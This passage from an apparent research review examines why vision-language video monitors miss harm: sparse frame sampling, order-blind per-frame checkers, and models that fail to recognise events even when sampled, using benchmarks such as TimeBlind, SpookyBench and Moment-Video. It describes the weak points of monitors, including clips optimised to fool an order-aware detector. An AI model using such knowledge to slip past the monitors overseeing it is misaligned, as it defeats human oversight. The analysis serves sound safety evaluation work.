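In an appendix, Li and colleagues justify this with the sampling theorem. They treat a clip of 192 frames as fully sampled, show that 32 evenly spaced frames skip the moments needed to answer a question, and attribute this to aliasing. They then present the extra frames as a way to meet the Nyquist threshold. But they don't measure the highest frequency in any video, so they can't know where the threshold is or whether 96 or 320 frames would reach it. Aliasing would also make something fast look slow, whereas the sample in their example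 only misses the relevant moments.

EchoPrune seems to work. With the same number of tokens, the open model LLaVA-OneVision averaged 52.1% on long-video benchmarks and similar tests with 32 frames, 53.8% with 96, 54.7% with 256 and 54.5% with 320. Better coverage would be enough to explain the gains. On another model, Qwen2.5-VL, keeping a *random* quarter of the tokens from 64 frames raised the average from 51.2% to 52.7%, compared with 54.5% for EchoPrune. Part of the benefit apparently comes from covering more moments, however the tokens are chosen.

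A more useful idea, which Li and colleagues also cite from the earlier benchmark LSDBench, is the lowest sampling density at which someone could answer a given question correctly. That density depends on both the question and the video, as it should for a monitor.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, apply the theorem properly, but not to events in the video. Many video models mark the time of each frame by rotating its internal representation at a fixed set of frequencies $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$. Sun and colleagues show that this roughly multiplies the attention between two tokens by

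$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(\omega_i \Delta t),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between them. This average ripples up and down as $\Delta t$ changes, so a crucial frame can get too little attention just because of when it falls. PAS shifts the timing slightly for half of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that decide how much weight each token gets, and this smooths out the ripples.

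The model's own time code has a known highest frequency, so the theorem applies to it. Sun and colleagues report that eight of their nine benchmarks meet the Nyquist condition, which means that the frames in those eight are close enough together for the time code, but not necessarily close enough to capture everything that happens. PAS raised accuracy on Kinetics-700, a collection of clips of human actions, from 44.9% to 48.2%, and generally helped most when frames were sparse. It may help a model use the frames it receives, but it can't supply missing ones.

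### The Low-Frequency Trap

*The Low-Frequency Trap* (Baskar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of how video models handle repeated events. It uses 2,190 simple generated videos, each 24 seconds long, in which a ball hits walls, an object blinks, or a diagram switches from one state to another. The videos contain zero to 12 events at frequencies from 0.5 to 4 Hz, with ten videos for each combination. The main model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, received about one frame per second and had to count the events.

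Baskar and colleagues call a count reliable at a given frequency if the model was right on at least eight of the ten videos for that count and for each smaller positive count.

| | Wall contacts | Blinks | State changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counts overall | 19.6% | 6.4% | 37.1% |
| Largest reliable count at 0.5 Hz | 10 | None | 12 |
| At 1 Hz | None | None | 12 |
| At 1.5 Hz | None | None | 2 |
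| At 2 Hz and above | None | None | Generally 1 |

These boundaries are rough because each combination has only ten videos. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score below 80% about a third of the time. But the difference between blinks and state changes is much too large to be due to chance. On the blinking videos, Gemini scored below the 11% it would have gotten by always answering "one".

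The main difference is probably that a new state stays on the screen until the next change, while a blink leaves nothing visible afterward. This difference also matters for recordings of agents' screens. At 1 Hz, each state lasts one second, so one frame per second should catch all of them. At 1.5 Hz, each lasts two thirds of a second, and the frames miss about a third of them. Gemini's limit fell from 12 changes to two between these frequencies, roughly where the coverage formula predicts missed states. Gemini counted state changes reliably at 1 Hz, twice the 0.5 Hz Nyquist frequency for sampling at 1 fps.

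Wall contacts are different because a model has to infer most of them from the ball's movement. If the ball goes back and forth between two walls, one contact per second means a full cycle every two seconds, which is the Nyquist frequency. Gemini's results for the ball stopped being reliable somewhere between 0.5 and 1 contact per second, so the theorem may well be the better guide here.

The regular timing of the events makes the test harsher than most real footage. At exactly 1 fps, every frame would catch the same point in the blink cycle at 1, 2, 3 or 4 Hz, and the frames would alternate between two points in the cycle at the other four frequencies. Baskar and colleagues list the regular spacing as a limitation.

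They also asked the model to list the time of each event and compared the list with the true times. On videos with at least five events at 2.5 Hz or faster, Gemini got 0.2% of the counts right and found 18.1% of the events. It reported 28% as many events as there were. At these frequencies, one frame per second provides 25 to 40 frames for every 100 events, so the 28% is about what one would expect from a model that never reports more than one event per frame.

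Baskar and colleagues then gave Gemini more frames of the bouncing ball. At 4 fps, correct counts rose from 19.6% to 29.3%, but the trace score, which measures how well the listed times match the real ones, fell from 36.6% to 3.7%. They conclude that extra frames can improve the final answer even when the model has not followed the events.

A simpler explanation may be that Gemini saw the contacts but dated them wrongly because it misjudged the time between images. In this test it received a series of separate images instead of a video. It listed about as many events as before (0.72 for each real one, compared with 0.71), but the share of its times that matched a real event dropped from 59.2% to 4.7%. This wouldn't happen with every model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also received separate images and had an average trace score of 60.7% at 2 fps. Whatever the cause, a monitor's timestamps may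 be wrong even when its count is right, which is a problem if human reviewers only look at the moments it flags.

Frames chosen around the events helped far more. Gemini's accuracy rose to 68.6% when it was given three frames for each wall contact, taken at the moment of contact and a tenth of a second before and after it. This is an upper bound, because nobody could choose those frames without knowing when the events happened, and the model could use the number of frames as a clue to the answer. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to five contacts, fell to 57% at eight, and was close to zero from ten on. Similar frames raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on blinks to 76.4%, from 7.1% at 1 fps and 14.4% at 2 fps. Most of its errors on blinks therefore seem to come from frames that missed the blinks.

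On state changes, the same treatment reduced Gemini's accuracy from 36.8% to 6.3%. Baskar and colleagues suggest that the model needs the frames between changes to keep track of the current state. However, the treatment raised the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 26.6% to 69.4%, so this can't be true of all models.

More frames won't solve every counting problem. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark for counting repeated actions, notes that vision-language models still struggle to count things in single images, which involve no frame sampling. Liu and colleagues write that a frame taken during an event may not show how often an action was repeated. In *Time Blindness* (2025), a test with patterns that exist only in the changes between frames, four older models scored 0% at every frame rate from 1 to 30 fps, while people did better as the rate increased.

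Baskar and colleagues also used about 150 real clips of people exercising, which have the clutter and camera movement that their synthetic videos lack. Gemini's correct answers were mostly on clips with fewer than four repetitions. Since the team couldn't control how fast people exercised, these clips don't show how much of the failure was due to sampling.

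## Harm that shows only in the order of frames

A monitor can receive every relevant frame and still miss harm that shows only in their order. Viewed one frame at a time, footage of someone taking a wallet out of a coat looks much like footage of someone putting it back. An AI agent that emails a confidential file and then asks for permission produces much the same screenshots as one that asks first.

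When harm shows only in the order of frames, checking every frame individually will not reveal it, because each one looks safe on its own. The monitor has to analyze how the frames follow one another. This failure is easy to confuse with poor coverage, because in both cases a harmful clip passes and every frame the monitor checked looked safe. With poor coverage, however, an unsafe frame fell between the samples, and checking more frames will find it.

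### Why a frame-by-frame checker cannot see order

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, give a short proof. Suppose a clip $V$ consists of frames $f_1, \dots, f_T$, and a classifier gives each frame a harm score $s(f)$. The checker takes the highest score,

$$b(V) = \max_{1 \le t \le T} s(f_t),$$

and blocks the clip if $b(V)$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Stream's rule of applying the strictest action that any frame triggers works in much the same way.

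Now shuffle the clip. The shuffled version $V_\pi$ contains the same frames, so the classifier produces the same scores in a different order, and the largest number in a list doesn't depend on the order of the list:

$$b(V_\pi) = \max_t s(f_{\pi(t)}) = \max_t s(f_t) = b(V).$$

The checker must therefore block both versions or pass both. If the original clip is harmful and the shuffled version is not, the checker gets one of them wrong, whatever the threshold and however good the classifier. The same is true of a checker that averages the frame scores, or one that turns each frame into a list of numbers, averages the lists and classifies the result.

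The proof doesn't cover a checker that samples by position. Cao and colleagues tested one that scores eight evenly spaced frames out of 97. Their clips last about four seconds, so it checks roughly one frame every half second, the same rate as Amazon's Rekognition. Shuffling changes which frames sit at the eight positions. Suppose ten consecutive frames show a weapon and all fall between two checked positions, so the clip passes. After a random shuffle, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the ten lands on a checked position, and the checker would then block the clip. The verdicts would differ only because the checker sampled different frames, so the difference wouldn't show that it can detect their order.

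However, if no frame in the clip scores above the threshold, no sample of its frames will include one that does, whether or not the frames are shuffled. On these clips, a checker that samples frames is as insensitive to frame order as one that scores every frame.

The practical question is whether harmful and harmless recordings contain the same frames, even if nobody uploads shuffled videos. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result that covers this case. If the unordered collection of frames has the same probability distribution under two labels, such as "speeding up" and "slowing down", it carries no information about which label is right. No method that ignores order can then do better than always choosing the more common label.

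Real footage will often fail to meet this strict condition. Luan and colleagues note that if clips of accelerating objects are shorter than clips of slowing ones, or end with the object in a different place, a model can work out the answer from the unordered frames. A thief may look over his shoulder before taking the wallet. If there is a clock in the corner of the picture, a model that can read it could put the frames back in order. An order-blind monitor could therefore still catch some harmful sequences by reacting to frames typical of them, but it would also flag harmless videos with similar frames.

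### How often every frame looks safe

To measure how much harm a frame-by-frame checker misses, Cao and colleagues used the open video generator LTX-Video to make clips of accidents, hazards and self-harm, based on harmful concepts from a safety benchmark. The image classifier Q16 scored eight frames from each clip individually. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, then judged each clip as a whole from eight frames read in order.

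Of 1,968 clips, 107 passed the eight-frame checker although the judge rated them harmful. The team then ran Q16 on all 97 frames of each of these clips. It flagged at least one skipped frame as unsafe in 35 clips and no frames in the other 72. Checking every frame would thus have caught about a third of the clips that got through, but it would have meant processing about twelve times as many frames.

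Of the 107 clips, 102 came from a category of actions that break down into innocent-looking stages, where 12% of clips got through. In the only other category the team tested, the danger comes from a link between innocent elements, and only 0.4% of clips passed the checker and were also rated harmful by the judge. The team generated the clips to show this kind of harm, so these rates are weak evidence of how common it is in ordinary uploads. The team also tested a typical moderation system rebuilt from open-source parts instead of a live service.

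The split between 35 and 72 also depends on Q16. "No unsafe frame" means that Q16 scored every frame below 0.45, though a person might still find some of those frames harmful. This threshold was chosen so that Q16 would flag 5% of harmless clips, but the team had only 30 such clips, and resampling them gave thresholds from 0.28 to 0.88.

A better image classifier might find some of the harm that Q16 missed. The team had saved 29 clips from other runs, and every frame in those clips had passed Q16. Qwen2.5-VL, given one frame at a time, flagged seven of the clips. It might have flagged more if the team had asked a different question. For most of these clips, they asked whether the single image depicted an unsafe action that "emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", and the natural answer for any single image is no.

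### What people saw in the same clips

Cao and colleagues also recruited 110 people online to rate 61 of the saved clips, including the 29 above, and 64 harmless ones. Each person saw the clips in only one of five forms and rated how harmful they were from 0 to 100. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block.

| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
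| Video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

People who saw eight stills, roughly one frame every half second, recognised most of the harm that others saw in the full video, so sampling at that rate loses fairly little for these clips. The frame-by-frame checker receives much the same evidence but discards most of it by scoring each frame separately.

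The drop to 16.0% for shuffled video somewhat overstates the importance of order, since 97 frames in random order are hard to make sense of. Reversed video is a better comparison because it plays smoothly, and people blocked even less of it. The cleanest test would have been to show people the eight stills out of order, but the team tried this only with the Qwen judge. On 64 saved clips, the judge's average harm score was 0.68 with the eight frames in order, 0.51 with them shuffled and 0.40 with them reversed.

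The study's participants apparently read the same description of harm as the judge, including the phrase about the sequence of frames. This wording may have discouraged them from blocking single frames, but it would not easily explain why a reversed video, which is also a sequence, got such low ratings.

### An order-aware detector

As a first step towards a remedy, Cao and colleagues tested whether the Qwen judge itself could tell harmful clips from shuffled versions of the same clips. They report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.74 for the judge and 0.84 for human ratings. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful clip higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A checker that takes the highest score over all frames also gets exactly 0.5 on this test, because every clip has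 the same score as its shuffled version.

The authors admit that their comparison is partly circular, because the judge that acts as the detector also determined which clips counted as harmful. A clip entered the set only if the judge gave its ordered version a high score, and some of those scores were probably too high by chance. Those clips would probably score lower after almost any alteration, so part of the gap between the ordered and shuffled versions may have nothing to do with order. The human ratings largely avoid this problem, since the team didn't use them to select clips. People also agreed with 87% of the judge's harmful verdicts on ordered clips.

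The judge seems to use frame order less than people do. It called 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while a majority of viewers did so for only 11%. A model that uses order better might therefore score above 0.74.

But a high AUC on this test wouldn't be enough for a working monitor. The harmless examples were scrambled videos, whereas a platform needs to tell harmful clips from ordinary ones. The team did not measure how many ordinary videos the detector would flag by mistake. The detector's AUC also fell to 0.52 on clips optimised to fool it, although the per-frame checker could then catch some of them.

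### Whether video models use the order they receive

The proof of order-blindness doesn't apply to most vision-language models, which receive frames in sequence along with information about their positions. These models could use the order, but experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

X-CLIP, a model that measures how well a video matches a text, also has access to frame positions but barely uses them. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the frames of 168 real clips of people in action, the average match score went from 0.2429 to 0.2430. The model's AUC for telling the original clips from the shuffled ones was 0.499, about chance. Some vision-language models also make little use of frame order on particular tasks. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames slightly raised Qwen3-VL's score on one set of emotion clips.

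*What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, 2026) tested this more directly by giving five small open models sequences of four to eight frames and asking whether something was wrong. When random noise replaced one frame, the best model noticed up to 99.6% of the time. When two neighbouring frames were swapped, no model did better than 57.4%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. People spotted between 75% and 92% of the swaps, depending on the source of the videos.

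### Time Blindness and TimeBlind

Two tests of this ability have almost the same name and very different results. *Time Blindness* introduced SpookyBench, a benchmark of 451 videos whose patterns exist only in the changes between frames. Each video looks like television static. In most of them, the specks inside a hidden word or shape drift one way while those outside drift the other. People see the word or shape because they group the specks that move together, but it disappears if they pause the video. People identified 98% of the content, while every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

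*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of short videos of recognisable scenes. The videos in each pair share the same people, objects and background but differ in what happens over time. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. Each pair comes with two questions whose correct answers flip between the videos, and a model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Random guessing would get credit for one pair in 16 on average. A model that gave the same answers for both videos would get half of the individual questions right but no pairs, so scoring by pair exposes order-blindness that ordinary accuracy can hide.

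People solved 98.2% of the pairs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 48.2% at one frame per second, even though it answered 76.2% of the individual questions correctly.

| Frame rate | SpookyBench, people | SpookyBench, four models | TimeBlind, GPT-5 | TimeBlind, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fps | 0% | 0% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| 5 fps | 12.8% | 0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| 10 fps | 59.4% | 0% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
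| 30 fps | 95.6% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The models' score of 0% on SpookyBench at 1 fps is not very informative, since people couldn't recognize anything at that rate either. At 30 fps, people recognized nearly everything and the models still recognized nothing, so sparse sampling cannot be the whole explanation. Two models still scored 0% after the researchers trained them on up to 1,100 such videos.

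The researchers conclude that these models have no mechanism for extracting motion from successive frames. The size of the specks may also contribute. They are only one to three pixels wide, so a model that shrinks each frame may blur them before comparing frames. In either case, the models could read the outlines once someone drew them. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1% when the researchers used conventional software to compute where the motion changed and drew those boundaries onto the frames. A developer could add these boundaries to a monitor's input, but this might not help much with real footage, because GPT-4o got only 3.5% right with them on the SpookyBench videos made from real moving scenes.

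SpookyBench is also a much narrower test than the term "time blindness" suggests, because a model can fail on its videos of moving static and still be sensitive to the direction of time in ordinary footage. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports this sensitivity in V-JEPA, a family of models that learn by predicting video. Reversing a clip tended to turn "pushing" into "pulling", and on a measure of this effect V-JEPA scored nine times as high as another model, VideoPrism. Yet *Time Blindness* reports that a V-JEPA model trained only to detect whether a SpookyBench video contained anything did little better than chance.

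TimeBlind is the better guide to whether a monitor could distinguish taking a wallet from returning it. It also provides the clearest evidence that some models use order. When Li and colleagues shuffled GPT-5's frames, its score fell from 46.3% of pairs to 3.0%, and its accuracy on individual questions fell to 49.6%, about the same as guessing. GPT-5 still uses order far less reliably than people do.

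The models did worst on questions about how an action unfolds, such as whether someone moved quickly or slowly, or gently or forcefully. Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.3% of these pairs and GPT-5 solved 32.4%. This weakness is worrying in a monitor that has to tell rough handling of a person from gentle handling. Sparse sampling may account for some of the errors, because the average video lasts 8.5 seconds and yields only eight or nine frames at 1 fps. But at 5 fps Gemini 3 Pro still failed on 44% of all pairs, and at 10 fps every model the team tested did worse than at 5 fps.

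### Results from newer models

The strongest models in both tests date from 2025, so the scores may well understate what current models can do. Some informal evidence suggests progress on moving static. In 2026, the designer Eric Lu released Ghost Font, which hides text in moving dots by the same method as SpookyBench. Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* says the font confuses today's models, but adds that some developers got models to read the text by explaining the trick or letting them analyse the animation frame by frame. Users have reported that GPT-5.6, when asked only what a recording said, ran motion-analysis software on it and found the message.

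A monitor that receives a set of frames and answers straight away can't do this. It would need the original video, tools for analysing it and a reason to suspect that the motion mattered. Running those tools on every clip would cost more.

Evidence on small open models is more systematic and less encouraging. In November 2026, Luan and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B on questions about the speed and frequency of movement. The last two had also been tested on TimeBlind. The three models scored between 15.7% and 32.4%, where guessing would give 24.4%.

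The team then trained the models on 4,000 simple synthetic clips, most of them designed so that the unordered frames would not reveal the answer. For example, it paired clips of objects speeding up with reversed versions that show them slowing down. Average accuracy on four benchmarks of motion and order rose by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 4.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 5.1 for Molmo2-8B. As a control, the team repeated the training with each clip's frames shuffled, and average accuracy changed by less than one point, so the improvement came from learning to use order and not just from extra practice with moving objects. This suggests that, for ordinary kinds of motion, the weakness comes at least partly from the training data, and that developers can reduce it without designing a new kind of model.

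## When the event is sampled and the model still misses it

Sometimes a frame shows the gun, the order of the frames doesn't matter, and the model still overlooks the gun. To separate this failure from a gap in the sampling, let $C$ be coverage and let $R$ be recognition, the share of the events in the sampled frames that the model identifies correctly. If only the frames can reveal the event, the monitor detects a share

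$$D = C \times R.$$

For a 0.54-second event, $C$ is 54% at one frame per second and 100% at two. Doubling the frame rate therefore raises detection from 49% to 90% when recognition is 90%, but only from 16% to 30% when recognition is 30%, for the same number of extra frames.

### The Moment-Video test

Researchers can measure recognition only if they know which events appeared in the model's frames. Liu and colleagues checked this for part of Moment-Video, their benchmark of brief events, published in June 2026 and later revised. The full benchmark has 1,000 videos with one question each. Annotators rejected questions that a viewer could answer without seeing the event.

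Almost half of the questions (472) ask how often something happened, such as how many shots a player fired. Another 308 ask for a description of an action, 135 ask whether something happened or changed, and 85 ask about the consequences of an event. Most questions are open-ended, and a language model grades the answers against a reference answer. Its grades agreed with human annotators' about 97% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, a model gets credit only if it picks the right option in every order the team tried.

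The best of the 34 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%. At 1 fps, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. Fifteen people, who gave 300 answers in total, scored 84.3%. Excluding five other participants for quality reasons may have raised this figure a little. The strict multiple-choice rule probably also widens the gap between people and models, since people apparently answered each question only once.

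The top score depends heavily on how ByteDance's software prepares the video. Seed-2.0-Pro scored 39.6% through ByteDance's own video interface, whose frame selection is not public. When the team supplied up to 64 frames at 1 fps instead, its score fell to 24.0%. The smaller Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3% to 33.1% and overtook it. The main ranking therefore reflects both how well the sampled frames cover the event and how well the model recognizes it.

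### Raising the frame rate

Liu and colleagues ran four models at higher frame rates.

| Model | 1 fps | 5 fps | 8 fps | 16 fps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% | 25.7% |

Both Gemini models gained about ten points between 1 and 5 fps, with no clear gain at higher rates. With 1,000 questions, differences of two points could easily be due to chance. The Qwen models gained much less. They received at most 128 frames at the three higher rates, so these rates all produced the same input for videos longer than about 26 seconds. But 79% of the videos are shorter than 20 seconds, so the frame limit can't be the main reason for the small gains.

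The comparison is cleaner when limited to videos short enough to stay within the frame budget. On 299 of these, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 17.1% at 1 fps to 31.8% at 8 fps. On sets of 200, Qwen3.6-27B rose from 24.5% to 32.0% and Gemma 4 31B from 19% to 25%. Qwen3.5-27B gained half a percentage point, and InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5 points. At 8 fps, a half-second event spans about four frames, yet all five models still failed on at least two thirds of the questions.

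### What GPT-5.4 had in its frames

The study includes an audit of 300 questions, which depend on the 609 events that the team timed. Half of these questions depend on two or more events. Two annotators examined the frames each model had received, along with the question and the reference answer. They labelled the evidence "Full" if it was sufficient to answer the question, "Partial" if some was missing, and "Miss" if there was none. This is stricter than checking whether a frame's timestamp falls within the event, because a frame taken during a throw may not show which way the ball went.

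For GPT-5.4, raising the sampling rate from 1 to 8 fps increased the share of events visible in the frames from 41.7% to 90.0%, but accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 32.7%.

| GPT-5.4 | Full | Partial | Miss | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions at 1 fps | 65 | 110 | 125 | 300 |
| Correct at 1 fps | 25 (38.5%) | 13 (11.8%) | 29 (23.2%) | 67 (22.3%) |
| Questions at 8 fps | 253 | 31 | 16 | 300 |
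| Correct at 8 fps | 90 (35.6%) | 4 (12.9%) | 4 (25.0%) | 98 (32.7%) |

The number of correct answers in each group is its size times its accuracy, and together they reproduce the totals:

$$\frac{25 + 13 + 29}{300} = 22.3\%, \qquad \frac{90 + 4 + 4}{300} = 32.7\%.$$

The higher frame rate increased the Full group by 188 questions. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 18% of the questions outside that group at 1 fps (42 of 235) and 36% of the questions inside it at 8 fps. Full evidence thus roughly doubled the chance of a correct answer. For 188 questions, that difference should add about 33 correct answers, and the actual increase was 31.

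If every question had full evidence and recognition stayed at 35.6%, GPT-5.4 would score about 36%, only three points more than at 8 fps. The 1 fps recognition rate of 38.5% would give a slightly higher score, but that rate comes from just 65 questions. Both scores are far below the human score.

Only 40 of GPT-5.4's 233 wrong answers at 1 fps came from questions with full evidence, compared with 163 of its 202 wrong answers at 8 fps. The model would still have gotten most of the questions it missed at 1 fps wrong with enough frames, so looking only at the 1 fps errors would make sampling seem more to blame than it was. A developer can check for this by rerunning a monitor on incidents it missed and giving it every frame around the event.

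The four open models in the audit show the same pattern. Raising the frame rate from 1 to 8 fps increased the share of events visible in their frames from 44.3% to between 94.3% and 97.4%, but accuracy rose only six points for Qwen3.6-27B and five for Gemma 4 31B. It rose 1.3 points for Qwen3.5-27B and fell 1.3 points for InternVL3.5-30B. On Baskar and colleagues' blinking videos, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once its frames showed the blinks.

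The audit did not test how well people answer from the sampled frames without knowing the reference answer. Its annotators already knew the answer when they judged whether the frames were sufficient, so they knew what to look for. The human score of 84.3% comes from people who watched the videos, not the sampled frames. People given only the frames might score lower, in which case some of the apparent recognition failures would be due to weak evidence.

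### Right answers without the evidence

At 1 fps, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 29 of the 125 questions (23%) for which its frames contained no relevant evidence. The four open models scored 20% to 24% on such questions, so these correct answers probably have more to do with the questions than with any one model.

Some answers are easy to guess because the correct count is often a small number and multiple-choice questions list the possible answers. Six models that received only the text of all 1,000 questions scored between 3.4% and 14.6% overall. They correctly answered 10% to 27% of the multiple-choice questions and 1% to 11% of the open-ended ones.

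The rest of the video may also contain clues, despite the annotators' screening. Tree damage in a storm, for example, makes lightning a reasonable guess even if no frame shows the flash. When the team removed the frames showing the relevant events, three open models still got 13% to 16% of the answers right.

GPT-5.4 did better with no evidence (23.2%) than with partial evidence (11.8%), but the two groups contain different questions. Questions about one event usually have either full evidence or none, while questions about several events often fall in the Partial group and are harder to guess. Partial evidence can also mislead. A model that receives frames of two out of four shots may confidently answer "two", while one that receives frames of none has to guess and might say "four".

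These lucky answers also inflate the recognition rate. Suppose GPT-5.4 would have guessed 18% of the answers in the Full group correctly without using the evidence, as it did on the other questions at 1 fps. Then it needed to recognise only about 22% of the events to reach 35.6% accuracy. This correction is rough because the groups differ, but it matters for monitoring because a monitor that flags videos by guesswork will also flag many harmless ones.

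### Removing and shuffling frames

The models do make some use of the frames that show the event. Removing these frames cut Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the 300 audited questions from 30.7% to 15.7%, Gemma 4 31B's from 25.3% to 14.7%, and InternVL3.5-30B's from 20.7% to 13.0%.

Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy less, by 7.9, 5.2 and 2.4 points for the same three models on all 1,000 questions. For the first two, the largest drop was in counting, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 21.4% to 11.0%. This makes sense, since four consecutive frames of one jump can look like four separate jumps once they are out of order.

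Shuffling the frames did not reduce accuracy on questions about whether something happened or changed, but removing the frames that showed the event did. Of the 40 such questions in the audited set, Qwen answered seven correctly with the event frames and two without them. Gemma's correct answers fell from ten to four and InternVL's from seven to three. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a monitor looking for one visible act mainly needs to recognise the frame that shows it.

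### Finding the right moment

A model may fail to recognise an event because it never picks out the right frames from its input. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to give the start and end times of the events needed to answer each question. The models located all of these events for at most 10% of questions, even though about 97% of the events had at least one frame in the input.

This test is demanding because a predicted interval counts only if it overlaps the true interval for at least half of the total time the two cover. For a 0.54-second event, a prediction of the right length must start within 0.18 seconds of the true start. The models were right more often on questions where they had located every event, but none answered more than 44% of those questions correctly.

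The team also tested AKS and A.I.R., two methods that choose frames by their apparent relevance to the question. Each supplied 64 frames, and neither reliably did better than evenly spaced frames.

| Model | Accuracy with even spacing | Change with AKS | Change with A.I.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.0% | +0.9 points | +1.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.4% | −0.2 points | −0.9 points |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 10.4% | −0.1 points | −0.7 points |

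Even spacing already put a frame inside 582 of the 609 events, so the other methods had little room to improve on it. AKS covered 567 events and A.I.R. about 560, because both concentrated frames in some parts of the video and left gaps elsewhere. Selecting frames by relevance might help more in an hour of footage, where 64 evenly spaced frames would miss nearly all half-second events.

For 43 questions, the models received every frame of the video, so sampling left out nothing in the recording. Even so, Gemma answered only 13 correctly, Qwen 9 and InternVL 5.

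Accuracy also falls as videos get longer. Averaged over all models, it was 22% for videos of 10 to 20 seconds, 17% for 20 to 60 seconds, 12% for one to three minutes, and 4% for anything longer. Sampling can account for part of this drop, because 64 frames spread over three minutes capture only about one in five half-second events.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested at 8 fps, correctly answered only one of the 21 questions on videos longer than three minutes. If Google's interface passed on all eight frames per second, the model had more than 1,400 frames for each of these videos, almost certainly including several of each event. It may have failed to pick out those frames among all the others. With only 21 videos, though, the questions may just have been harder. The result is still a concern for monitoring, which often involves hours of footage.

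### When more frames lower accuracy

Extra frames can make a weak model worse. On Moment-Video, Keye-VL-1.5-8B fell from 15.6% at 1 fps to 13.8% at 8 fps, and VideoLLaMA3-7B fell from 11.8% to 9.6%. In *LazySloth*, Mukherjee, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found much larger drops on clips of facial expressions, head gestures and conversations, which were a few seconds long. They tested two small open models at 1, 12 and 24 fps and with every frame (about 31 fps).

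On RoomReader, a set of online conversations, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B's accuracy fell from 47.0% at 1 fps to 11.5% when it was given every frame. On SEMPI, a dataset about social engagement, it fell from 54.0% to 32.7%. When the model could reason before answering, the drops were larger, from 56.0% to 4.0% on RoomReader and from 56.3% to 1.2% on SEMPI. Gemma 4 E4B's results changed much less.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that these models are limited by their ability to use the frames they already have, since the clips fit easily within the context window. However, guessing would apparently score about 50% on both datasets, so Qwen did not show much ability at 1 fps either. A score of 1% or 4% on a two-way choice is far too low for random guessing, so perhaps the long input stopped the model from giving a usable answer. This would still be a serious failure for a monitor, but its developer could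 easily notice it by checking for invalid output.

The facial expression clips test recognition better because Qwen scored well above chance on them. Its accuracy there fell from 32.5% to 26.7%, but results varied so much between runs or settings that the drop may not be meaningful.

*EgoMonth* (2026), a benchmark of first-person video recorded over a month, argues that redundant frames can dilute the decisive moments, which is one possible reason extra frames might hurt. In its example, VITA-1.5 scored 41.6% on counting events with 16 frames, while Qwen2-VL 7B scored 36.8% with 256. Because these are different models, the comparison is weak evidence of the effect of frame count.

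Training can improve recognition without extra frames. *Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) trained a model to focus on actions instead of the surrounding scene. At 4 fps, it scored 3.3 points higher than the original model on MotionBench, a test of fine movements. Raising the original model's frame rate from 2 to 4 fps added only one point.

### Newer models

The 34 models in the revised Moment-Video paper don't include Gemini 4, GPT-6 or any version of Claude, so the score of 39.6% probably understates what current models can do. Results from a different test suggest considerable progress. *VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 four-option questions about 100 clips of sports, fights, dance and other fast action. The clips last about a minute, and the evidence for an answer lasts a median of 0.90 seconds. Gemini 4 Argon got 80.8% right with one frame per second, and 88.1% when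 it could request closer looks at up to 24 frames per second.

These scores are not comparable with those on Moment-Video. The questions give the approximate time of the action, and guessing would get a quarter of them right. Gemini 4 Argon also wrote the questions, which may favour it. The older Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 65.6% at 1 fps, but some of the wrong answer options came from mistakes in that model's descriptions of the clips, so the test may be unusually hard for it.

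Counting remained the weak spot. Gemini 4 Argon got 42.9% of the counting questions right at 1 fps and 69.0% with closer looks.

A companion paper, *Rethinking Video Agents* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tracks how answers changed on what appears to be the same set of questions. Its figures imply that closer looks corrected 125 of Gemini 4 Argon's 192 wrong answers but made 52 of its 808 right answers wrong. In 33 of those 52 cases, the model was still right after its first round and switched to a wrong answer later. Qwen3.7-Flash corrected a third of its wrong answers but got a fifth of its right ones wrong. A closer look can therefore make a monitor withdraw a correct flag, though this was rare for the strongest model.

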